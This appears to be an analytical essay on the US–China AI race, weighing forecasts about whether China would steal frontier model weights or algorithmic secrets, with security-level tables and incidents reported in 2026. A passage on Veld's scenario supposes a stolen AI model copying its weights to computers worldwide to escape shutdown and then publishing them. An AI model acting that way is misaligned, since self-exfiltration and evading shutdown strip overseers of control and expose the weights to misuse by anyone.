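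The assumption with the least support is that China has no easier way to catch up than stealing weights. Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training models on the outputs of the two labs' models, a practice called distillation, while few thefts of weights are known. Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, told Khanna's committee that leading AI researchers consistently tell him China's rapid progress is due to distillation of American models and access to American chips. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

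This shows that China can make progress without stealing weights, but it is weaker evidence about the theft Aschenbrenner describes. Distillation requires a model's outputs, so if a company uses an automated researcher only in-house, rivals can't train on its outputs without stealing them. The model most useful in a takeoff may therefore also be the hardest to imitate. Weight theft would then matter more than it has so far, provided the company keeps the model to itself.

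### Would stealing the secrets be enough?

The most serious alternative to weight theft is the theft of algorithmic secrets, which Aschenbrenner discusses in *Lock Down the Labs*. He argues that companies need to protect these secrets years before they need the same level of protection for weights. He thinks failing to protect the secrets is probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

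He values the secrets by comparing them with chips. He estimates that better algorithms improve compute efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, so each year a developer needs only about a third as much compute for the same result. At that rate, a two-year lead in algorithms is equivalent to having 10 times the compute, and a four-year lead to having 100 times. He thinks American companies could gain an advantage in this range by keeping their secrets. By comparison, he thinks US export controls raise China's compute costs perhaps threefold.

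If these figures are applied to the race in *AI 2027*, a Chinese company with half the leader's chips and algorithms two years behind would have the equivalent of one-twentieth of the leader's compute. Stealing the algorithms would raise that to one-half, even if the company acquired no more chips and copied no weights.

Aschenbrenner also expected developers to run short of internet text to train on, after which any further progress would require new methods. He writes that China could match American capabilities with those methods but would be stuck without them, however many chips it had. His main historical example is also about a secret. In 1940 Enrico Fermi reluctantly kept his measurements of graphite unpublished, and German physicists, relying on an incorrect measurement of their own, chose heavy water over graphite for their nuclear project. They could have used Fermi's result without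 any American equipment.

If Aschenbrenner is right, weight security can't decide the lead by itself. A company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose its advantage if an employee took its methods to a Chinese competitor. Aschenbrenner rejects the objection that stolen methods are hard to use without the tacit knowledge of the people who developed them. He thinks Chinese engineers already have the practical skill to carry out large training runs, and that someone could explain the rest, such as a better model structure, in an hour's call.

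His predictions about secrets are hard to check. In June 2024 he expected key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but a successful theft of ideas may leave no public trace. He also expected a few American companies to pull far ahead of everyone else unless their secrets leaked. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models partly because they performed near the frontier. Leaks could explain that performance, but so could distillation or independent discovery. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that the leading American companies were at most two months apart at the end of 2025. Either the secrets have spread quickly or they were worth less than he thought. If they were worth less, stealing them is a weaker substitute for stealing weights.

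Aschenbrenner's best answer is that secrets and weights matter at different times. He calls stealing the weights an even easier path for China because China wouldn't have to train its own advanced model.

How much stealing the training methods helps a thief depends on the speed of the takeoff. If China steals them two years before the intelligence explosion, it has time to train its own automated researcher, and guarding the weights afterward does the US little good. If China steals them only months before, it may not have time to finish training. In the faster branch of romeo's *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China runs out of time, and the US keeps its lead because its weights are secure, even though its methods are not.

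## Forecasts in which weight theft is secondary

Some forecasters expect chips to settle the race between the US and China, whether or not anyone steals a model. Others expect Chinese companies to build equally dangerous models themselves, only months later. Still others want companies to guard their weights mainly against terrorists, because they doubt that any company can keep out a determined superpower. Each of these arguments can fail while the others hold.

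### Anthropic's two futures

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures for AI in the US and China and doesn't mention weight theft in either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the essay in May to argue for tighter export controls and other policies. The company expects transformative AI by 2028 and treats compute as the most important input.

In the first scenario, the US closes the gaps in its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, makes distillation harder, and speeds up AI adoption at home and among its allies. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a much better model that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

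In the second future, the US leaves the gaps open or loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. (The introduction also describes China "even overtaking America," but the full scenario does not.) China does well even with slightly weaker models because it gets them into its economy and armed forces faster. Chinese companies also sell cheap models and datacenters abroad. They can export their older chips because they have American chips to use at home.

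Anthropic's explanation for China's recent progress doesn't involve stolen weights. Chinese companies have talented researchers and have made up for their shortage of chips by smuggling them, renting American chips in other countries and distilling American models. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to the Financial Times, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which current law allows because it covers chip sales but not remote use. If the US stopped all this, Chinese companies would have to rely mostly on domestic chips. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

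Better algorithms could make up for fewer chips, but Anthropic argues that the country with more chips will also tend to discover more algorithms, because researchers find them by running experiments, which take compute. It expects this advantage to grow as AI does more of the research. The same mechanism keeps DeepCent behind after the theft in *AI 2027*. But a spy who copies a method doesn't have to repeat the experiments behind it, so Anthropic's argument about discovery doesn't address the concern in *Situational Awareness* that China could close much of the gap by stealing secrets.

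Some of what Anthropic says suggests that weight theft would do harm, and it never argues otherwise. In the second future, using American models for AI research helps Chinese companies close the gap. A stolen copy would give them the same help, and American companies couldn't cut it off by closing an account. Anthropic also says that a government controlling a model with a new military capability could field it within weeks.

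If China stole the best American model in the first future, its lag would shrink from 12–24 months to the number of weeks it needs to get the model running. A larger American lead makes the theft more valuable. The US would lose its commanding lead for a while, but China would probably fall behind again because it would have less compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that if the US tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The first future therefore depends on secure weights as well as chip controls, though protecting weights isn't among the policies Anthropic recommends there.

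The second future is better evidence that theft is secondary. In it, China is a few months behind without any theft, roughly as far behind as DeepCent is after the theft in *AI 2027*, in August. If smuggled chips and distillation can get China that close, it has less reason to risk a major operation against an American company. But distillation works only while American companies sell access to their best models.

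*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a skeptical reply in the newsletter ChinAI, questions seven of the essay's assumptions. The first is that everything decisive will happen within two years because transformative AI will arrive by then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an earlier version of the two-scenario argument in January 2025, in which such AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027. ChinAI asks why the date has moved.

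If compute decides the race, the outcome depends heavily on when the race takes place. Export controls give the US the largest advantage in the years before China can make enough good chips of its own. In the slower branch of romeo's *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, the race lasts long enough for China to overtake the US in chip production. Someone could fully agree with Anthropic about the importance of compute and still expect China to win a race that lasts into the 2030s.

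### A Chinese Mythos without a theft

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, imagines a Chinese model with the same abilities. The fictional model, GLM 6, is developed by a real company, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

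Nobody steals anything in the story, and the contributors don't explain how Z.ai builds the model. They assume that some Chinese company will build one soon. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang had predicted in June that a Chinese model would match Mythos before the end of the year, and the contributors thought the release of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, showed that he could be off by only a few months. In one version of the story, the US government complains that China distilled the model, but the contributors don't elaborate.

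They are more interested in what Beijing would do next, and they write three versions:

- Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model. A few days later, security professionals discover that GLM 6 can find unknown vulnerabilities as well as Mythos can. Washington decides that banning a file anyone can download would be silly and tells American companies to release an open model of their own.
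- Z.ai lets government ministries and important state-owned companies use the model first. Officials keep evaluating it because nobody wants to be blamed for releasing it. Eventually Z.ai sells access to the full model and publishes the weights of a weakened one.
- The state keeps the full model for itself and uses it to hack less prepared countries. Paraguay is frightened into dropping its recognition of Taiwan.

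So only one of the three versions has an open-weight model with dangerous abilities. Four contributors gave their probabilities.

| | Open release | Staged access | Kept by the state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

On average, the forecasters don't expect an open release, though each gives it at least a 20% chance. All of these figures assume that the model arrives, so they don't measure how likely a Chinese company is to match Mythos without stealing it.

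If Tang is right, a Chinese company will match Mythos about eight months after its limited release, so stealing Mythos in April would have given China the same capability about eight months early. That would have been somewhat useful, especially for hacking, because defenders with early access to Mythos spend those months repairing their software. But the advantage would have been temporary, since China would have had the capability by the end of the year anyway.

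The best case for thinking that theft makes little difference depends on how fast the leader is moving. An eight-month gap is modest at normal speed, but it amounts to 80 months of algorithmic progress if the leader has been moving ten times as fast throughout. ChinaTalk covers when China gets a dangerous capability and who is allowed to use it, but doesn't describe a takeoff. A country can have a very dangerous model without being near the lead. In the staged version, American models pull further ahead while Chinese officials are still evaluating theirs.

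Irene Zhang, the only contributor who rates a secret model the most likely of the three outcomes, points out that nobody has high-confidence estimates of how much AI compute China has. Satellite images can reveal datacenters, but not which chips are inside or how heavily a company uses them. This also affects Anthropic's argument, because a forecaster who thinks compute decides the lead has to work with rather poor data on one of the two competitors, and a secret project would make that data worse.

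### Does China have a motive?

One online critic of *AI 2027* thinks the difference between American and Chinese algorithms is too small to explain why China nationalizes its AI research in mid-2026, which he thought the scenario attributed partly to slow algorithmic progress. He put the difference at about 0.5x at that point, apparently meaning the 50% speedup that OpenBrain gets from its own AI. A well-run research lab can outperform a badly run one by several times that much, so good management might cancel it out. He also thought government officials would hardly notice a difference of this size.

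The objection applies to the theft as well, because in *AI 2027* China's intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights as China falls behind on algorithms. Dean's multipliers for the two companies still differ by only 0.5 in December 2026, two months before the theft. If both companies kept up those speeds for a year, OpenBrain would gain six months of algorithmic progress on DeepCent, which DeepCent's engineers would notice but a minister might not.

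I don't think this objection casts much doubt on the theft itself. In *AI 2027*, China has spies inside OpenBrain who know what Agent-2 can do, so it doesn't have to rely on public releases. Its leaders also consider future models when they debate whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better one. And a government that already steals algorithmic secrets routinely doesn't need to be far behind to want the weights. The objection casts more doubt on the timing. If officials can't see the gap until it is large, they may not attempt the theft until after OpenBrain has improved its security.

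The critic also complained that *AI 2027* never considers why Chinese companies publish their weights, and he suggested reasons for the Chinese government to let them continue. Free models reduce the profits that Western companies can expect, which could discourage investors from paying for more datacenters in the West. China may also benefit from widespread AI if power comes from combining AI with industry, where China is strong. And publishing weights makes China look generous next to a country that restricts exports.

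If he is right, China could weaken the American lead by undercutting it, without copying anyone's best model. ChinaTalk's Jordan doubts that Beijing has such a strategy now, though he thinks one may be emerging. He points out that the benefits to China of open release are diffuse, while the harm falls on a security state that doesn't want to give everyone hacking tools. Chinese AI companies also need revenue to train their next models. These objections apply most strongly to the best models, so a habit of publishing ordinary ones may not last into a takeoff. Anthropic says that Chinese companies already seem to be keeping their best models proprietary.

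### Guarding weights from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls weight theft by a rival superpower concerning, but argues that publishing the weights of a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction "may pose a far greater threat." Nobody can take back published weights, and terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make a bioweapon with them.

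They therefore recommend enough security to stop well-funded terrorist groups and employees who would leak a model for ideological reasons, but explicitly advise against trying to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. This probably corresponds to roughly SL3 on RAND's scale rather than SL5, although RAND doesn't define a level for terrorists.

Part of their reasoning is that protection against superpowers could take years of extreme effort and would require companies to get rid of many of their best people. At most American AI companies, Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers, and many of the others would struggle to get a security clearance. Those who remained would have to move somewhere isolated. Aschenbrenner expects security to slow companies down and thinks it's worth it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the researchers who had to leave would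 take their talent abroad. If some of them went to work in China, China would gain part of the advantage that the security measures were supposed to protect.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that a country can't keep a decisive lead in AI, because its rivals would sabotage the project first. It calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state is racing toward a superintelligence that could dominate everyone else, its rivals have reason to interfere whether or not they expect that state to keep control of the system. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks on datacenters and finally to physical attacks. Very secure datacenters don't solve the problem, because they take years to build and a rival can threaten other targets.

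Hendrycks and colleagues include weight theft in their example of how a conflict might escalate. They group it with covert sabotage of a rival's training runs, which they rank as more severe than ordinary spying and less severe than open attacks on datacenters. The grouping is slightly odd, since stealing a copy leaves the original working, but theft can end a monopoly, which is what the rival wants. On this view, a leader that makes its weights impossible to steal may only leave its rivals with more destructive options. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that extreme security would itself raise the risk of escalation.

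This is the most interesting argument for making weight theft secondary, because it would still apply if the weights were perfectly secure. But it depends heavily on deterrence working. Rivals have to notice a dangerous project, agree that it is dangerous and damage it badly enough, all before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that fully automated AI research could give the first country to achieve it an advantage lasting years or even indefinitely. If deterrence failed and such a project went ahead, a stolen copy might be a rival's only way to stay competitive, and theft by a superpower would be at least as important as Aschenbrenner thinks.

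Keeping weights from terrorists also depends more on keeping them from China than the recommendation implies. If China steals a model, the model is no safer from terrorists than China's copy is. In Veld's scenario, the copy of Agent-4 in China sends its weights to computers around the world before DeepCent finishes shutting it down, and in November it has them posted on every public platform it can reach. A human employee with strong views about open AI could also post the weights publicly.

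Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial answer. They think even bitter rivals will cooperate out of self-interest to keep weapons from terrorists, as the US did with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They propose an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. China would have its own reasons to guard a dangerous model, however it got it. But such an agreement wouldn't make a Chinese datacenter secure or stop a model like Agent-4 from escaping.

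Protection doesn't have to stop a superpower to be useful. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* makes this point about companies that can't resist top cyber operations. If only China can steal the weights, the leader's lead is in much less danger than if any criminal group can, and far fewer people could misuse the model.

### Leaving theft out

Anthropic and ChinaTalk leave weight theft out of their scenarios, but this isn't evidence that either thinks it unimportant. Anthropic wants Congress and the White House to change their policies on chips and distillation, whereas weight security is largely a company's own responsibility. ChinaTalk's contributors want to know what Beijing would do with a very capable model, and the answer might be much the same if China had stolen it. To show that theft doesn't matter, either would have to include a theft and explain why it doesn't change the outcome.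 Hendrycks and colleagues come closest, since they think a leader that prevented theft would face sabotage instead.

Weight security can also matter most in a scenario without a theft. In the faster branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China loses because it never gets the weights. The table therefore distinguishes stories that don't mention theft from stories in which China tries or wants to get the weights.

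| Scenario | Is there a theft? | When? | What does it transfer? | What decides the lead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027* | Yes, one | February 2027 | Agent-2, then OpenBrain's best model | Mostly compute, after the theft has shortened China's lag |
| Veld | Yes, two | Early 2027 and October 2027 | Agent-2, then Agent-4 and the research insights it shares | The second theft and a US shutdown put China ahead; compute puts the US back in front |
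| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, faster branch | No, but China wants the weights | – | Spies pass on algorithms and code only | Secure weights, because China has no time to repeat the training run |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, slower branch | No | – | Spies pass on early news of a new method | Chip production |
| Situational Awareness | A warning, not a dated forecast | Worst just before the intelligence explosion | An automated AI researcher | Security of weights and secrets, and how fast each side builds datacenters |
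| Karnofsky's Magma scenario | A risk throughout | Before or after Magma aligns its model | A powerful model, possibly an unsafe one | Whether the careful company keeps its weights long enough to use its lead |
| Anthropic, first future | Not mentioned | – | – | Tighter chip controls, less distillation and faster adoption; the US leads by 12 to 24 months |
| Anthropic, second future | Not mentioned | – | – | Loose chip controls, distillation and faster Chinese adoption; China is a few months behind |
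| ChinaTalk | Not mentioned | – | – | Not the question; Beijing decides who may use a model China already has |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One possible move against a rival | When a project looks threatening | A copy of the rival's model | The threat of sabotage, which is meant to stop anyone from getting a decisive lead |

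## When a theft becomes possible, and whether it could be repeated

A state has reason to steal a model once the model is valuable enough to justify the effort, and it can succeed only while the developer's security is too weak to stop the attack. In *AI 2027*, the model is valuable enough by January 2027, when OpenBrain has Agent-2. The scenario bases OpenBrain's defenses on Dean's security forecast, which scores both OpenBrain and DeepCent at intervals up to December 2027.

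### OpenBrain's climb to level 5

On Dean's version of RAND's scale, a company reaches a level for weights if it has a 95% chance of holding off the matching kind of attacker for two months. For secrets, he imagines ranking everything the company learned in the past month by usefulness and taking the top 10 kilobytes, a few pages of text. The company reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of this, about 170 words.

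| Security level | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBrain, weights | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, secrets | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5 |
| DeepCent, weights | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5 |
| DeepCent, secrets | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

In late 2024 Dean rated weight security at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2. He assumed that about 1,000 of their employees worked with the weights in daily research, which made it hard to guard against insiders. Google, an older company, might have been at level 3. He expected little improvement in 2025, because DeepSeek's free models were close to the best American ones and the companies gained more from giving staff easy access than from tighter security. In the scenario, the leading models start to speed up AI research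 in 2026, a six-month lead over China begins to matter, and OpenBrain reaches level 3.

After China steals Agent-2, the US government steps in to help. Dean expects going from security level 3 to level 5 to take about a year, even with top government priority and AI that is better at cybersecurity than any person. OpenBrain passes level 4 by August and reaches level 5 in December.

Level 3 security protects against criminals and insiders, so in February OpenBrain can't count on stopping any capable state. By August it should be able to stop a routine operation by an intelligence agency, but not the operations that states reserve for their top priorities. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 5 in April to 25 in August and 1,000 in December, so it gets security that can resist a determined superpower only after most of the takeoff has happened.

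The levels don't give the probability of a theft. A developer at level 4 has less than a 95% chance of stopping a top-priority operation, which could mean 90% or 10%. Dean's table therefore doesn't show how likely China was to get Agent-2, or how likely it would be to get a later model.

OpenBrain's secrets are less secure than its weights almost throughout. They reach level 5 in December 2027 in Dean's table, but in 2028 in his text. At the end of 2026, about 2,000 OpenBrain employees have access to a good share of the most valuable recent secrets, and he estimates that 20 of them are leaking to China. This 1% rate is twice his starting figure of 0.5%, which is roughly the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. OpenBrain cuts access to 200 people by August 2027, one of them compromised, and to 100 by December, none of them compromised. If OpenBrain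 secured its weights in the spring, China could still collect methods into the summer.

China secures its own project faster, partly because it fears American cyberattacks and partly because most of its computing is at one site. In April, DeepCent's weights are at security level 4.2 and OpenBrain's are at 3.8. If Dean is right, China's copy of Agent-2 would be at least as hard for terrorists to steal as the original.

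### What the security professionals expected

Dean bases parts of the forecast on two anonymous polls at events organized by FAR.Labs, a workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Participants could agree, disagree or stay neutral in the November 2024 poll, and gave probabilities in the January 2025 poll.

| Statement | Date | People | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A state will most likely steal leading weights from a US company before 2030 | Nov 2024 | 27 | 78% agree, 15% neutral, 7% disagree |
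| No company will reach SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help | Nov 2024 | 27 | 63% agree, 19% neutral, 19% disagree |
| With a budget above $100 billion and top defense priority, the government could get a whole AI project to SL5 in under six months | Nov 2024 | 27 | 22% agree, 22% neutral, 56% disagree |
| Washington would notice a state's theft of leading weights in 2027 in under a month | Jan 2025 | 10 | 46.9% |
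| On learning that China had stolen a strong hacking model, Washington would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months | Jan 2025 | 10 | 32.8% |
| OpenAI's planned Stargate computing cluster, or one of similar size, will meet SL5 before 2028 | Jan 2025 | 10 | 41.5% |
| A US government project with 200 top researchers would include a spy or coerced person despite screening | Jan 2025 | 10 | 51% |

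These numbers are weak evidence. Even if the 27 had been a random sample of security professionals, the share of the whole profession that agrees about a theft before 2030 could be anywhere from about 59% to 89%. They weren't a random sample, and people who go to a workshop on AI security are probably more likely than their colleagues to think somebody will steal a model.

The 78% is also a share of people rather than a probability, so someone who thought a theft 55% likely would have counted the same as someone who thought it 99% likely. The statement covers any leading American model over five years, whereas the scenario in *AI 2027* depends on China stealing one particular model in a specific month.

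The January results are even weaker. Dean reports ten participants and a response rate of 90%. In November the same rate meant 27 answers from 30 people, so the January figures may come from only nine people. If one of the nine had answered 80% instead of 20%, the average would have moved by almost seven points, so the decimal places are not meaningful.

Poll participants gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would discover the theft within a month, and a 41.5% chance that a big American datacenter would reach SL5 by the end of 2027. Dean starts from these figures and raises both, the first only slightly. He expects the government to find out within four weeks and OpenBrain to reach SL5 around the end of 2027. His reason is that AI progresses faster in the scenario and the government pays more attention to it. This is plausible, but both changes help the US. The participants thought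 each outcome was less likely than not, and if either failed to happen, China would have more opportunity for another theft.

### Whether to steal now or wait

China's leaders in *AI 2027* expect to get only one chance, so they have to choose which model to steal. Suppose China's own multiplier is 1.5. Stealing a model that raises it to 2 gains 0.5, while stealing a later model that raises it to 3 gains 1.5, which is three times as much. Waiting is therefore better as long as the later attempt has more than a third of the earlier one's chance of success. If China thinks it has a 60% chance today, it should wait unless it expects its chance to fall below 20%.

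These are roughly the multipliers of the latest Agent-1 and of Agent-2 at OpenBrain. China has fewer chips and would gain less from either model, but if both gains shrank by the same fraction, the threshold would still be a third. By Dean's scores, waiting would barely reduce China's chance of stealing the weights, because OpenBrain's protection of them improves from 2.7 to 3.3 during 2026 and neither score is high enough to keep out a state.

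The calculation so far ignores the time China loses by waiting. Suppose it cares about how much progress it makes over the next 12 months:

- If it steals the weaker model now, it gains an extra 0.5 for 12 months, which adds up to six months of ordinary algorithmic progress.
- If it waits two months for the better model, it gains 1.5 for ten months, or 15 months of progress. The later attempt now needs 40% of the earlier one's chance of success.
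- If the better model is six months away, the later attempt needs two-thirds of the earlier one's chance.
- At eight months, waiting pays only if China's chance doesn't fall at all.

A thief that might go unnoticed has less reason to wait, because it can take the weaker model now and may be able to come back. Suppose an early theft is sure to succeed, the US has a 47% chance of noticing it, and China can't steal again if the US notices. Stealing now then gains China 0.5 for certain, plus a 53% chance of a second attempt that would add another 1 if it succeeded. Waiting is better only if the later attempt has more than about a 52% chance of success, compared with a third when only one theft is possible. This again leaves out the time lost. So if the January participants were right about detection, *AI 2027* may have China waiting too long.

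By this calculation, if OpenBrain announces that it will reach SL5 by a certain date, and China believes this will cut its chances of success by more than two-thirds, China does better to steal the current model before then. A developer can avoid giving China this reason to hurry by keeping its security schedule private, although spies inside the company may learn it anyway.

The formula also breaks down late in a takeoff. In August 2027 OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10, so a theft could raise DeepCent's multiplier by at most 15. In December the multipliers are 1,000 and 200, so the gain could be up to 800. Judged by expected gain alone, China should wait until December even if its chance of success fell to 2% of what it was in August. But the race may be over by then. The faster the leader is moving, the more a thief loses by waiting, so at some point it has to settle for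 a weaker model than it could hope to steal later.

### Why China steals only once in AI 2027

The scenario leaves out a second theft, a choice one of its authors called a toss-up. He gave two main reasons for it. The first is that OpenBrain and the national security agencies could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower. The second is that China is only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027, so it would gain too little from another theft to justify the extra effort.

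In the scenario, OpenBrain makes theft harder mainly by limiting how much data can leave its datacenters. This slows the company's progress only a little. Agent-3 is about 10 terabytes, so another theft like the one in February would take more than three months. A billion-dollar operation might still succeed, but American intelligence agencies are confident that they would at least know about it in advance.

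A three-month delay may be all OpenBrain needs. DeepCent is only two or three months behind, so a copy that arrived three months old would be about as good as what DeepCent already had. A limit on transfers can therefore make theft pointless, even if it is still possible, as long as the delay is longer than the thief's lag. The two reasons are therefore stronger together than separately.

However, transfer limits are less effective against theft of smaller or compressed models, and Dean himself expects the leading model to shrink from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 5 in December.

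The argument that China would gain too little from a theft holds for the spring but not for the late summer. In April DeepCent's multiplier is 4 and OpenBrain's is 5, so China would gain very little. By August the multipliers are 10 and 25, though DeepCent is still about two months behind. Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better at AI research than any human. China's leaders passed up Agent-1 because they expected a later model to be more useful, and by the same reasoning they should want Agent-4 badly.

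Someone who commented on the scenario before its release thinks China would probably have stolen from OpenBrain again, taking at least what Agent-3 or Agent-4 had learned in post-training and probably the full weights. He considers a single theft less likely but still plausible. He also notes that OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes good in December, and that such a short takeoff leaves time for only a few operations lasting a month or more. The disagreement is therefore over whether China would steal one of the three models or two, possibly all three.

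A second theft can be more likely than not even if each attempt would probably fail. If China's attempts to steal Agent-3 and Agent-4 are independent, a chance of about 29% for each gives it an even chance of stealing at least one, and 40% for each gives it a 64% chance. Someone who thinks China stole Agent-2 fairly easily has to believe that OpenBrain's security improved a great deal in a few months to put the chance for each later model as low as 29%.

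### Greenblatt's three stages

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects several thefts. He sets out this view in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, a short post about what might happen if transformative AI arrives soon, and gives rough security levels for three stages of AI.

| Stage | Security | What he expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI that speeds up the labor in AI research tenfold | Perhaps SL3 or lower | States can steal it easily if they want to, though they may not yet treat AI as a top priority |
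| AI that outperforms top human experts | Perhaps SL4 or lower | States are more aware of its importance, and one probably steals it |
| Very superhuman AI | Better, partly because AI works on security | Security is good enough to prevent theft, though the effort to steal it could be unprecedented |

For a model like Agent-4, Greenblatt and Dean disagree less about security than about whether the model is stolen. Agent-4 roughly fits Greenblatt's middle stage, and Dean puts OpenBrain at about SL4 when Agent-4 appears. Greenblatt concludes that a state probably steals such a model, whereas nobody does in *AI 2027*. Either outcome is possible at SL4, which doesn't guarantee protection against a top-priority operation. Dean is more optimistic than Greenblatt about security in the earlier period. Dean puts OpenBrain's weights at about SL4 by June 2027, when the company's research multiplier is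 10. Greenblatt expects SL3 at best in his first stage, which is only slightly less advanced, because a tenfold speedup of labor alone gives a research multiplier below 10.

Greenblatt wrote the post because people had concluded from DeepSeek's releases that the gap between the US and China was smaller than they had thought. He hadn't changed his mind much, since he already expected China to steal American models and secrets. He thinks the US would do the same if Chinese companies were ahead and kept their models private. He says better Chinese companies would still matter, because they could adapt a stolen model faster and because a smaller US lead would make it harder to win support in Washington for strong security.

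His levels are guesses, which he marks with "perhaps", and he gives no probabilities. The last level is the most uncertain. He expects AI to help defenders enough to stop a theft of very superhuman AI, but AI also helps attackers, and a rival that has already stolen an expert-level model could use it to try to steal the next one.

### How quickly could a leader reach level 5?

The argument that a theft would happen only once depends on how fast a developer can improve its security. Dean estimates that this would take a year. Nevo and colleagues thought the necessary measures might take five years, but they didn't assume a national emergency or superhuman AI.

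SL5 doesn't rule out theft either. Dean's standard allows up to a 5% chance of theft in each two-month period. A developer that only just met it and faced a new, independent attempt every two months would have a 26% chance of losing its weights within a year and a 46% chance within two. In an online discussion of a safety plan, one participant took SL5 to mean that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail 80 to 90% of the time over two years. To have an 85% chance of lasting two years, a developer would have to keep the chance of theft to about 1.3% in each two-month period. These calculations are simplified, because the most serious operations take years and are not a series of independent two-month attempts. But people who agree that a developer needs SL5 may have quite different amounts of protection in mind.

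A former security professional answered that nobody would get 80% protection for two years if the file were in use and stealing it were a top priority for a foreign state. He doubted that even RAND's recommended measures would achieve it, and he was sure that companies wouldn't adopt them in full. The requirements for isolation and a secure supply chain would basically shut a developer down. In his experience, organizations that hear what real protection takes tend to choose something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. He would rather prepare for what happens after a theft.

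This is one person's experience, but it fits the view of most workshop participants, who doubted that any company would reach SL5 without pressure and help from the government. If he is right, Dean's date of December 2027 is too early. OpenBrain might build SL4 security, call it SL5, and wrongly believe it was safe from a second theft.

### What was known by the end of 2026

No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a proprietary model's weights by the end of 2026. When American officials and companies talked about Chinese copying, they mostly meant distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency and two other federal agencies warned about it in September. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his June testimony to a House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) spoke mainly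 about the hacking abilities of leading models. He also warned about distillation but didn't mention stolen weights. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, through which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other members share information about threats, so he might have known of a theft but not been free to say so in public. In his letters to the companies, Khanna asked about every known attempt, which suggests that Congress didn't know whether a theft had occurred.

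There were many other security failures. In October federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report from November.

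Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had been warning the company's leaders about lax security since before ChatGPT. Most of the company's code was in one shared repository, so anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects they didn't work on. In July three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into that repository with help from one of Anthropic's models. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the weights nor all of the critical details of its models.

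The Hacktron break-in is a rough test of Dean's forecast for secrets. Three researchers with an AI model fall somewhere between the attackers that levels 2 and 3 are meant to stop, so their success fits Dean's score of 2.4 for OpenBrain's secrets at the end of 2026. Since OpenAI says the weights weren't there, the break-in doesn't test his score of 3.3 for weights.

Other known cases also involve secrets more than weights. In January a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology for China. In late October the startup Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached internal channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user account records.

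Developers don't claim that they can keep out a state. OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protecting itself against insiders, criminals and nation-states, but didn't say how well that protection works. One of Reuters' sources said that in August the executive in charge of a new security initiative moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on it. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, thinks competition is too intense for AI leaders to give up speed for security, even to protect against America's main adversaries.

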